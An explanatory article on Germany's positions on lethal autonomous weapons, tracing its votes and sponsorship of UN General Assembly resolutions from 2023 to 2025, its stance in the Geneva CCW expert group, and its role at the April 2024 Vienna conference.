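# Germany at the UN General Assembly resolutions and the 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons

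## The two UN forums and Germany's position before 2023

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. UN documents usually call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Since 2014 states have discussed whether such weapons need specific rules, at first mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In 2023 Austria and a group of partner states also brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, which decides by majority, and in April 2024 Austria hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna. Germany supported the New York process but insisted that any treaty be negotiated in Geneva. How compatible those two positions are depends on what each forum can do and on what German governments had committed to before 2023.

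### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Germany has for decades owned the Patriot air defence system, which an operator can switch to a mode in which it identifies incoming missiles and fires at them unaided, because a human would often be too slow. The political scientist Frank Sauer, in *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, cites Patriot and the weapons control systems of German frigates as cases of autonomy already in service. Sauer's test is whether humans have handed the "critical functions", selecting and engaging targets, to the machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also starts from what a system does on its own after a human has activated it, as the German peace organisation DFG-VK notes in *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2024).

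Under that functional definition, autonomous weapons have existed for a long time and many armies depend on them. France has preferred a much narrower definition. A French defence ethics committee reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation and act without human commanders assessing the situation. War on the Rocks pointed out that such weapons do not yet exist. A ban based on the French definition would therefore not take away any weapon that armies now have, while rules based on the functional definition would apply to existing air defences.

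Sauer considers the dispute over definitions secondary because almost any weapon will soon be able to select and attack targets at the press of a button. For Sauer, the useful question is what humans must still decide, and where. A frigate on the high seas may defend itself automatically against cruise missiles, but infantry using a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) in a town should choose the target themselves. This approach works well as guidance for an army, but diplomats still have to define what they want to prohibit, so the dispute keeps coming back.

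### Geneva: the CCW and its expert group

The CCW is a framework convention dating from 1980. Its rules are in five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in Geneva would most likely become a sixth protocol. The convention had 128 states parties in November 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), compared with 193 UN members. The United States and Russia are both parties to the convention.

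In 2016 the CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and any party may send one. Its best-known product is a list of 11 guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies in full to all weapons systems. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons for legality and guard them against hacking and theft, without holding back peaceful uses of the technology. The last principle, (k), describes the CCW as an appropriate framework for the issue. The principles are not binding, but Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted some 40 states of the "Alliance for Multilateralism" as champions of them.

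The parties found it harder to turn principles into rules. At one point, after informal bargaining behind closed doors, they renewed the group's old mandate with only minor changes, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. In November 2023 they gave the group a more definite task. It was to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without prejudging the instrument's nature, and to report to the CCW's review conference in 2026. The group agreed on a text in early September 2026, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

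Consensus here means that a text passes only if no party formally objects, so one delegation can block a result that all the others accept. In practice, the others tend to weaken the text until the objection is dropped. The review conference of November 2026 is a clear example. Nearly 100 states had spoken in favour of negotiating binding rules. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

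*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) traces what happened to that proposal almost hour by hour. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegations have not agreed on. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night the majority retreated to "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two on Saturday morning the text on the screen still referred to states negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

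States are now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed this as a significant step forward. States can begin drafting, but any move to a binding protocol will again need consensus.

### New York: how a First Committee resolution works

The General Assembly handles disarmament and international security in its First Committee, which meets each October and in which every UN member has a vote. One or more states draft a resolution, circulate it and negotiate the wording. Other states may sponsor it, which is a stronger sign of support than a vote in favour.

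The committee acts on drafts in a fixed order, which the chair set out in October 2023 in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 25th meeting* (2023). It takes the drafts in clusters by subject. Delegations first make general statements, in which sponsors can introduce their drafts. Next, states can explain their votes in advance. The committee then acts on one draft after another without interruption, and the remaining delegations can explain their votes afterwards. Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote.

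A state can also ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, which the committee holds before it votes on the whole resolution. These votes are useful evidence because they record which paragraph a state opposed or abstained on, even if it went on to support the resolution.

Under rule 128 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, sponsors may not explain their vote on their own draft, either before or after the committee acts. A government with reservations therefore has a reason to vote for a text without sponsoring it. The rule also means that a sponsor's silence at that stage doesn't show that it had no doubts.

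A draft that the committee approves goes to the plenary Assembly, usually in December. The same states vote on it again there, sometimes with slightly different totals, and the text becomes a General Assembly resolution only after it passes this second vote.

With such a resolution the Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, convene talks or put a subject on the next year's agenda. It can also call a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did in 2016 for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. It cannot oblige states to disarm or attend negotiations. Germany has experienced these limits in its work on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. Canada introduced a draft on this treaty, prepared with Germany and the Netherlands, at the meeting where the chair explained the rules. The Assembly had called for the treaty 30 years earlier, but the Canadian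 delegate reported that negotiations had still not started.

### Why Austria opened a second track

Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who worked on the 2023 resolution, gave the reasons for it a few months later in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). The main one was the CCW's consensus rule, which lets a few states block progress. Another was that the convention had 126 parties at the time, while the Assembly could also hear from all the states outside it. Bilgeri also stressed that armies were already developing such weapons and that the chance to regulate them in advance was closing. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called on states to negotiate binding rules by 2026.

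As a modest first step, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General in resolution 78/241 of December 2023 to collect the views of states and report back in 2024. Bilgeri wanted to go well beyond this, writing that the hesitancy of a few states should not keep the rest from creating a binding norm.

The objection to negotiating a treaty without the hesitant states is that they include major military powers. The United States and Russia belong to the CCW, so a protocol they accepted there would restrain powerful armies, whereas a treaty among willing states might mostly restrain those that never planned to build the weapons. This is a serious argument for Geneva, but it assumes that these powers will eventually accept a protocol. Sauer, writing in about 2022, thought that consensus in the CCW had been out of reach even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the events of the night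 of 20 November 2026 did not contradict him.

### What Germany had committed itself to

The Federal Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt) runs Germany's arms control diplomacy, and its staffing for the two forums overlaps. Thomas Göbel, Germany's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, also delivered the German Mission to the UN's *General statement of Germany in the general debate* (2022) to the First Committee in New York. From December 2021 the Greens held the ministry, in a coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal FDP. In opposition, the Greens had demanded a binding ban on autonomous weapons, outside the CCW if necessary.

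The three parties' coalition agreement, the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025*, was more cautious. It rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen" (completely removed from human control) and promised to push actively for their international "Ächtung". The word "vollständig" limits the promise to something close to the French category, so it does not cover Patriot. "Ächtung" can mean outlawing, but also condemnation or proscription in a looser sense. SWP (2021), a Berlin research institute that advises the government and parliament, had already observed that Germany's earlier call for an "Ächtung" need not imply a legally binding ban. The earlier wording, as SWP quoted it, also lacked the word "vollständig", so the new coalition had, if anything, narrowed the commitment.

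Sauer counted three coalition agreements in a row with a passage of this kind and complained that Germany still had no official national policy on autonomy in weapons. *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (2025), the next agreement, between the conservative CDU and CSU and the SPD, seems to contain no such passage, since its foreign and defence policy pages do not mention autonomous weapons. In those pages, the parties kept arms control as a long-term goal and promised the armed forces more artificial intelligence and more unmanned systems, including ones capable of combat.

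Germany set out its pre-2023 position most fully in a working paper submitted with France to the GGE and dated 27 September 2021, *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021). The paper follows a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons outright and regulating the rest. CCW parties would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons operating "completely outside human chain of command and control", and would implement this commitment through national measures.

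For other weapons with autonomous functions the two governments proposed conditions:

- States would review the weapons for legality and limit where and for how long they operate.
- Humans would have to understand the system, define its mission, including the types of target, and use their own judgement on whether an attack complies with IHL.
- Operators would approve any substantial change to the mission and be able to switch the weapon off, "unless technically not feasible".

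That last exception is broad and comes up more than once. France and Germany did not call for a treaty or a new protocol anywhere in the paper. They wrote of commitments, agreements and a compilation of national measures. They were much firmer about the forum, writing that the CCW "remains the appropriate forum" and that the framework "must be adopted" under it. They cited guiding principle (k) in support, although the parties had called the CCW only *an* appropriate framework in 2019.

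Besides working with France, Germany had joined Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others in a paper on human control over target selection, as SWP noted. In 2020 it held the first virtual international meeting on the subject, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots mentions in *UN diplomacy* (2020). In 2022 it returned to the GGE with a joint working paper that offered a structure for possible recommendations by consensus (Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022).

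The issue reached the General Assembly on 21 October 2022, when Austria read out the 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) in the First Committee. Germany signed it, as did France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which four years later would be among the opponents of a negotiating mandate in Geneva. The text had to be mild for all of them to sign it. It referred to "internationally agreed rules and limits" but did not promise a treaty. It also noted growing agreement on the two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, acknowledged that the drafters had sought broad appeal and left the contentious issues unresolved, and saw the statement's significance in the politics around it. Stop Killer Robots,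 in *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022), hoped it would lead to more ambitious diplomacy in 2023.

Signing in New York required no change of position from Germany, because the text supported continuing the work in Geneva. The 70 states praised the work done in the CCW, said that the 11 principles should continue to guide the GGE, and asked the Secretary-General to urge governments to make progress "towards an outcome at the GGE".

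## Germany's votes and sponsorship in the General Assembly

In autumn 2023, a year after the joint statement, Austria submitted a draft resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee, and Germany sponsored it. Austria submitted new drafts in 2024 and 2025. Germany did not sponsor the 2024 draft but voted for it, and for every paragraph put to a separate vote. Germany was not among the original sponsors of the 2025 draft.

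| Year | Draft | Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | German sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | L.56 | 78/241 | 164-5-8 | 152-4-11 | Original sponsor |
| 2024 | L.77 | 79/62 | 161-3-13 | 166-3-15 | None |
| 2025 | L.41 | 80/57 | 156-5-8 | 164-6-7 | Not an original sponsor |

Each count gives the votes in favour, the votes against and the abstentions.

### 2023: Germany as a sponsor

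The UN library's entry for the General Assembly draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists 27 original sponsors. Ten were NATO members, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The others included Mexico, New Zealand, Kiribati and Sierra Leone. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had signed the 2022 joint statement but were not among the original sponsors.

The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), has only four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly acts. The Assembly stressed that states urgently needed to address the problem, "in particular through the Group of Governmental Experts". It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of member and observer states on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to annex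 all the replies to his report. It also asked him to invite the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry to contribute. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2024.

The resolution did not force Germany to choose between the General Assembly and the GGE. The Assembly praised the GGE's "ongoing and valuable work" in the preamble and did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, or negotiations for one, anywhere in the text. The resolution gave the Assembly a report and a second year of debate.

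The committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023. It also voted separately on 11 paragraphs and kept all of them, according to the totals in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023*, a record kept by the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will. The paragraph noting a Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies received the most votes against, with five. No state voted against the request for a report, although 16 abstained. The majority was smaller in the plenary vote on 22 December, mainly because ten fewer states took part.

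Seventeen delegations, including Russia, the United States, China, India and Brazil, explained their votes in committee. As a sponsor, Germany was not allowed to. It is safe to assume that Germany voted in favour, but its reasons for sponsoring the draft are harder to establish because only Austria made a general statement on it.

### 2024: a vote for every paragraph

Austria submitted its next draft, L.77, with 15 other states on 17 October 2024. Austria told the committee that the new text responded to the Secretary-General's report.

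The main addition in UN General Assembly resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), was two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025 on the Secretary-General's report. All member and observer states, international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry could take part. They were to discuss the full range of views in the report, including proposals that the GGE had not yet examined in detail. The Assembly did not ask the meeting to negotiate or adopt anything.

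The sponsors also took care to protect the Geneva talks. The consultations were to take place "in full complementarity" with the GGE and help it fulfil its mandate. If possible, they were to take place after one of the group's meetings, and its chair was to brief the participants. The Assembly encouraged states outside the CCW to join the convention, or at least to attend the GGE as observers. It also called on the GGE to finish its work as soon as possible, "preferably by the end of 2025".

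The text was firmer in substance than its predecessor. The Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. It also noted, but did not endorse, the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a legally binding instrument that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

Germany voted for the text in the committee on 5 November and again in the plenary on 2 December, according to the committee's report and the UN General Assembly's roll call. Both times, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Several of Germany's eastern allies (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) abstained, as did Ukraine, Türkiye, China, India and Israel.

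The committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (2024), also contains the roll calls for 19 separate votes on paragraphs. Germany voted to keep every one. Three of these votes bear directly on the German position:

- On the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty, the result was 135-2-19. Poland and Russia voted against. The United States, Canada, Australia and South Korea abstained, while France and the United Kingdom voted in favour with Germany.
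- On convening the consultations, it was 133-3-19. Belarus, Poland and Russia voted against, and Canada, Czechia, Romania and the Baltic states were among those abstaining.
- On holding them in New York for two days, it was 131-4-20, the narrowest margin of all. Israel joined the opponents. Italy, a sponsor the year before, abstained.

The committee held no separate votes on the three operative paragraphs about the CCW and the GGE. Delegations disagreed about what the General Assembly should add to that work, and Germany sided with Austria in each vote on this question. An objection to a particular paragraph is therefore unlikely to be why Germany did not join the sponsors, since it could have abstained on that paragraph, as Italy did.

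### Why Germany did not sponsor the 2024 text

L.77 ended up with 28 sponsors, including the State of Palestine, which has observer status at the UN. Eighteen of the 27 original sponsors of 2023 were among them. The nine that did not sponsor L.77 were Cabo Verde, Germany, Hungary, Iceland, Italy, Kazakhstan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and North Macedonia.

Seven of those nine are NATO members. Of the ten NATO states that sponsored the draft from the start in 2023, only Belgium, Croatia and Norway did so again. Germany's decision was part of a wider pattern, although it is unclear from the lists whether the seven governments coordinated. The Netherlands may have had a separate reason, since a Dutch ambassador was chairing the GGE.

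There is no known public explanation of Germany's vote on L.77. Germany was free to explain its vote this time, but the UN's meeting summary, *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*, mentions no German statement on the draft. This is weak evidence that Germany gave none, because such summaries leave a good deal out.

Germany commented on the resolution ten days later, in working paper WP.13 for the annual meeting of the CCW parties in Geneva. Germany (2024) congratulated Austria and its co-sponsors on a text with broad support and called that support "a strong signal that the international community wants to finally achieve tangible results". It welcomed the emphasis on the GGE's centrality and thanked the sponsors for "taking on board so many member states' clear position" on the point. The thanks suggest that Germany or like-minded states had pressed for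 this emphasis during drafting, though the paper gives no details.

The rest of the paper defends the Geneva process. Germany called the GGE "the key international forum" and the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task. It promised to keep working there towards an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons and towards regulation of weapons with autonomous functions. It "sincerely" hoped the New York consultations would complement the GGE's work and help it make progress, but attributed no other value to them. It did not mention that it was missing from the list of sponsors.

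In the same weeks Germany introduced other resolutions, one on the Mine Ban Convention with Cambodia and Japan and one on ammunition with France. The closest comparison to L.77 is draft L.43, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which dealt with military AI more broadly. Germany was one of its 22 original sponsors, alongside Austria, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and another 43 states joined later. All seven NATO members that had dropped off the list of sponsors for the autonomous weapons resolution sponsored L.43, as did Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the Baltic states, which had abstained on L.77.

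A general reluctance to sponsor resolutions on military AI, or to sponsor them with Austria, therefore doesn't explain Germany's decision. One difference between the drafts is that autonomous weapons already had an expert group in Geneva, while military AI as a whole had no equivalent. Most plausibly, Germany was willing to attend talks in New York but not to be one of the states that created them. It may also have been considering its allies, given how the United States and the eastern members of NATO voted on individual paragraphs. Both explanations are weaker because Belgium and Norway, which have much the same alliance commitments as Germany, sponsored the text.

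### The dispute over the forum

Before the 2023 vote, Russia's delegate argued in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) that the sponsors' draft was "aimed at undermining the activities" of the GGE in Geneva, which he called "the only and best forum". He said the wording clearly showed an intention to move the subject to the UN. He added that all the key states developing such weapons took part in the GGE, and that it struck a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests.

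In the same speech, Russia opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium. It argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could perform some tasks more efficiently than human operators and with fewer errors. A state that wants no new rules has good reason to prefer Geneva, where it can block them, but Russia's point about participation is still valid.

The United States voted for the 2023 draft but attached conditions. It called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum" because diplomats there work with military, legal and technical experts. It rejected "a parallel process" or anything else that would weaken the GGE's central role. It also thought the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, and preferred the draft articles it had submitted with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom to clarify how IHL applies. A year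 later, the United States voted for the New York consultations. It abstained on only one of the 19 paragraphs put to separate votes, the one about the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty. Apparently it did not regard two days of informal talks under those terms as the parallel process it had opposed.

Stop Killer Robots wanted more than a supplement to the Geneva talks. It argued for a forum that every state could join and no single state could block. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, the coalition stressed that the New York talks would include all states for the first time. The Assembly could offer universal access at once. Escaping the veto was harder, because that would matter only once states negotiated, and the Assembly had not authorised negotiations.

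Germany's position falls between these views. Like Russia and the United States, it wants the GGE to remain central, but it does not accept that a debate in New York weakens the group. Resolution 79/62 supports Germany on this point because it explicitly subordinates the consultations to the GGE's mandate. Russia's charge therefore fits the text poorly, although it fits the ambitions of some supporters better. Bilgeri, the Austrian diplomat, had written openly about creating a norm without the hesitant states, and in 2024 the Assembly reaffirmed its own role in international peace and security, in a passage that was not in the 2023 text.

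Germany's deeper difficulty is that it defended the same forum as Russia and the United States, but for an incompatible purpose. Russia wanted to prevent a binding instrument, the United States wanted to clarify existing law, and Germany wanted a prohibition. Because the forum decides by consensus, Germany can get its prohibition only if the other two change their minds. Its votes in New York can be read as an attempt to pressure them, and its remark about the "strong signal" supports that reading. But such pressure works only if the reluctant states believe the majority might eventually negotiate elsewhere, and Germany has ruled that out for itself.

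### The consultations of 2025 and the later resolutions

The New York consultations took place in May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's speakers' list, *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, shows that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the GGE, briefed the meeting on 12 May before the delegations spoke, as the resolution had instructed. Germany made its own statement that day, between Brazil and the United States, in addition to the European Union's. China, which had abstained on the resolution, also spoke.

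That autumn Germany was again not among the initial sponsors of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), draft L.41. The list of 21 still included Belgium and Ireland. Kazakhstan, which had dropped out in 2024 along with Germany, had returned, and Cuba and Venezuela were new. In the committee's debate on 23 October, Germany aligned itself with the EU's statement in its *Statement on Conventional Weapons, UN General Assembly, 80th Session, First Committee* (2025). It began with small arms and ammunition, where it saw evidence that arms control could still progress despite "growing polarisation".

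The committee approved L.41 on 6 November 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This was closer to the German position than a new round of talks in New York, since it used the Assembly to put pressure on Geneva. The plenary adopted the text on 1 December. The UN General Assembly's catalogue entry gives the total of 164-6-7 without a roll call, so it does not show how Germany voted. Germany probably voted in favour, given its votes in 2024 and the fact that only 13 states opposed or abstained.

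A fourth resolution appears to have followed in autumn 2026. The Stop Killer Robots campaign announced it under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a figure that matches none of the earlier votes. The total alone does not show how Germany voted or whether it was again a sponsor.

The GGE kept working, which counts against Russia's prediction. From 2024 its chair developed a "rolling text", a draft that he revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to hold them "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, AFP reported. The resolutions in New York plainly did not stop this,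 though it is impossible to say whether they helped to bring it about. Opposition within the CCW from large arms producers, including the United States, Israel and Russia itself, weakened the Geneva outcome of November 2026, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

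## Germany at the Vienna conference of April 2024

Austria hosted a conference on autonomous weapons, "Humanity at the Crossroads", at the Hofburg in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, between the General Assembly's first and second resolutions. More than 1,000 people came, including delegates from 144 states, and Austria (2024) called it the largest global gathering on the subject so far. Germany spoke from the floor but had no minister or official on the podium. There is no known public text or recording of its statement. The best evidence of its position is one press report and the reply that the German government sent to the UN Secretary-General three weeks later.

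### How the conference worked

Austria linked the conference to the Secretary-General's report, for which resolution 78/241 had asked states to submit their views. The report reproduces replies received by 25 May 2024, so governments could still draw on the Vienna discussions in theirs. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's disarmament director, wanted "the strongest possible report", as Ermert writes in *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems*. Arms Control Today's *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up* describes a broader official aim of raising awareness and building momentum for "an international legal and normative framework". Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone had already hosted regional conferences. Most of these ended with a call for a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding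 Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024).

Ministers and heads of international organisations spoke on the first morning. Four expert panels followed, on the future of armed conflict, on human control and legal accountability, on human dignity and the ethics of algorithms, and on broader relations between humans and technology. States and other participants made statements on the second afternoon, and the *Provisional Conference Programme* (2024) allowed two and a half hours for them. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) lists 62 speakers, 56 of them for governments. If the timetable held, they had less than two and a half minutes each on average.

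Kmentt read out a Chair's Summary in the closing session, as the Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri recounts in Ethik und Militär. Austria had written it, and delegations neither negotiated it nor voted on it, so no state could block it, as any state could have done in the GGE. But such a text is not binding, and a conference of this kind cannot give anyone a mandate to negotiate or decide where negotiations should take place.

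The Vienna conference could widen the debate. In *Chair's summary*, in den Bosch (2024) reports that only 75 CCW parties attended the GGE's session in August 2024, about half the number of states in Vienna. The conference's influence on Geneva was probably indirect. Its Chair's Summary went to the Secretary-General, whose report became the subject of the New York consultations of 2025. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*, credits those consultations with giving the GGE's chair a "more diverse and comprehensive view".

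Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, reported that the Vienna conference reached wide agreement that states should regulate autonomous weapons, but no conclusion on exactly how. In Geneva four months later, In den Bosch acknowledged the conference's contribution and noted broad support for the two-tier approach, but delegations still disagreed on whether the weapons required any new law, and even on whether to put "human" before "control".

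### Germany's statement from the floor

The foreign ministers of Austria, Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone sat on the two high-level panels. Norway sent a state secretary, and an official from the Dutch foreign ministry helped moderate the first expert panel. No one from the German government had any of these roles. This shows little, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States also had no one on the high-level panels, and Austria may not have asked Germany.

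Germany's delegate is the fifteenth speaker on Reaching Critical Will's list, which identifies her only as "Ms.". Klare's report in the American journal Arms Control Today is the only one that describes Germany's position in Vienna. Klare's impression was that most participants favoured abandoning the CCW for a treaty, preferably one made through the General Assembly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had called the CCW process "a dead end". Klare names Germany among 12 states that echoed Aguirre's view and supported negotiations on such a treaty. According to Klare, a second group, including Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States, considered the CCW the most appropriate forum.

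Germany could have fitted either group, because it wanted a treaty and preferred Geneva as the venue. On 23 May it asked the Secretary-General for an additional protocol to the CCW, so its delegate probably did not tell the conference three weeks earlier to give up on that convention. More likely, she expressed support for a binding instrument and Klare counted Germany with the other supporters of a treaty.

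The division does not fit the other states well either. Ten of the 12, including Austria, Mexico and Germany itself, later joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which they said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. Italy, from Klare's second group, also joined. Some of these governments may have changed their minds in the 16 months between, but many of them evidently saw no conflict between a treaty and the CCW.

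Germany wrote in its reply of 23 May, which the UN General Assembly published with the Secretary-General's report, that the Vienna conference had "offered a valuable forum for exchanging views and searching for further common ground". It mentioned the conference alongside the regional conferences, a Dutch and South Korean process on responsible military AI, and a political declaration by the United States, and wrote that all of them intensified the debate and helped to develop "norms for responsible behaviour".

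Germany was friendly towards the Vienna conference but treated it as one useful discussion among several. It expected the "tangible results" to come from the GGE and did not describe the conference as a step towards negotiations outside that group.

### Austria, France and the United States

The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, opened the conference by calling it the "Oppenheimer moment" of this generation, after the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb. Austria wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In its submission, Austria proposed to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select people as targets in a way that violates human dignity. It wanted the rules to draw on human rights law and international criminal law as well as international humanitarian law, because police or armed groups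 might use such weapons outside a war.

Germany agreed with Austria on the need for a treaty and on the two tiers, but it based its proposed prohibition on IHL and was much more definite about where to negotiate the treaty. Austria praised the work of the GGE but did not insist on negotiating there. When Ermert asked whether Vienna was the prelude to a treaty process outside the UN, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, Kmentt answered that negotiations were urgent "in whatever format these are possible".

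France's position was closer to Germany's. France also spoke from the floor, and its reply to the Secretary-General has the same date as the German one. In that reply, which the UN General Assembly published alongside Germany's, France supported an additional protocol to the CCW. It called the convention "the most appropriate forum" because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns and includes the states that are developing military AI. France did not mention the Vienna conference, so it gave Austria less credit than Germany did, but the two governments wanted nearly the same outcome.

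The United States shared their preference for the CCW but not their wish for a treaty. Klare reports that it instead promoted voluntary limits through the political declaration that Germany also supported. According to Ermert, Cordula Dröge, the chief legal officer of the Red Cross, considered such voluntary commitments insufficient. Germany responded to that objection by supporting both the declaration and a treaty.

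In den Bosch, the GGE's Dutch chair, also addressed the conference. In his published speech, *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he thanked Austria and hoped that the exchanges in Vienna would "energize our discussion" in Geneva. He reminded the audience that the important actors in the field took part in the GGE, but admitted that its members had disagreed in March on whether they needed a definition of the weapons. Germany reasoned in much the same way in its written assessment, welcoming the conference because it might help the GGE.

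Alexander Hoppenbrouwers of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) was more suspicious of the conference. VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024) summarises his argument that the organisers wanted to push states to break with talks that were moving too slowly. He feared that pressing for a strict treaty without the hesitant states might fatally damage those talks. He recommended a lenient binding treaty with stricter voluntary measures, but conceded that even this might fail. Germany took a similar course, combining binding and voluntary rules and continuing to work with the reluctant powers.

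### Frank Sauer on functions instead of weapon types

Frank Sauer spoke on the second expert panel, on human control and accountability. He heads research at the Metis Institute of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, but he attended as a researcher, not as a government representative. Germany still had no official policy on autonomy in weapons, which Sauer had long complained about. The Netherlands had adopted one in 2021, as Ermert noted.

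Sauer advised states to regulate functions across the whole "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, instead of trying to ban a list of weapons. One example discussed in Vienna was new software in Ukraine that let some drones make the final decision on a target when jamming had cut the link to the pilot. Because the drone is the same model before and after the jamming, a list of banned types would either miss it or prohibit it even while a human was steering. A rule about whether a human selects the target would apply only once the human was no longer doing so.

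A list could also include the wrong weapons. Sauer gave the example of Patriot, an air defence system that people might label a "killer robot" (Ermert mistakenly describes it as an anti-ship missile). The German government also wants to keep Patriot out of any ban, but does so by classifying it as automatic rather than autonomous. Sauer's approach does not need that distinction, since it allows a machine to select targets in some situations and forbids it in others.

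States then have to agree on those situations, which is difficult. Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, offered a partial answer on the same panel. He argued that an attacker does not have to understand every algorithm but must be able to judge what the weapon will do in the circumstances. In his view, that requires limits on where and for how long the weapon operates, and states should ban weapons they cannot limit in this way. Verification would remain a problem, because a software update can add a function without changing anything an inspector could see.

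Sauer also disagreed with the Austrian minister about timing. An "Oppenheimer moment" suggests that states can still act before the weapons are in use. Sauer thought this moment had passed and preferred the term "Hiroshima moment". If he was right, a treaty would have to restrict weapons that armies already rely on, which is politically much harder than banning weapons that nobody has yet.

### The Chair's Summary

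In the Summary, Austria recorded a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach. Klare reports that, under this approach, states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully "or that are ethically unacceptable", and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024) quotes the passages on ethics and security, in which Austria states that human control "must prevail in the use of force", calls the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue", and warns that machines reacting to other machines could escalate a conflict.

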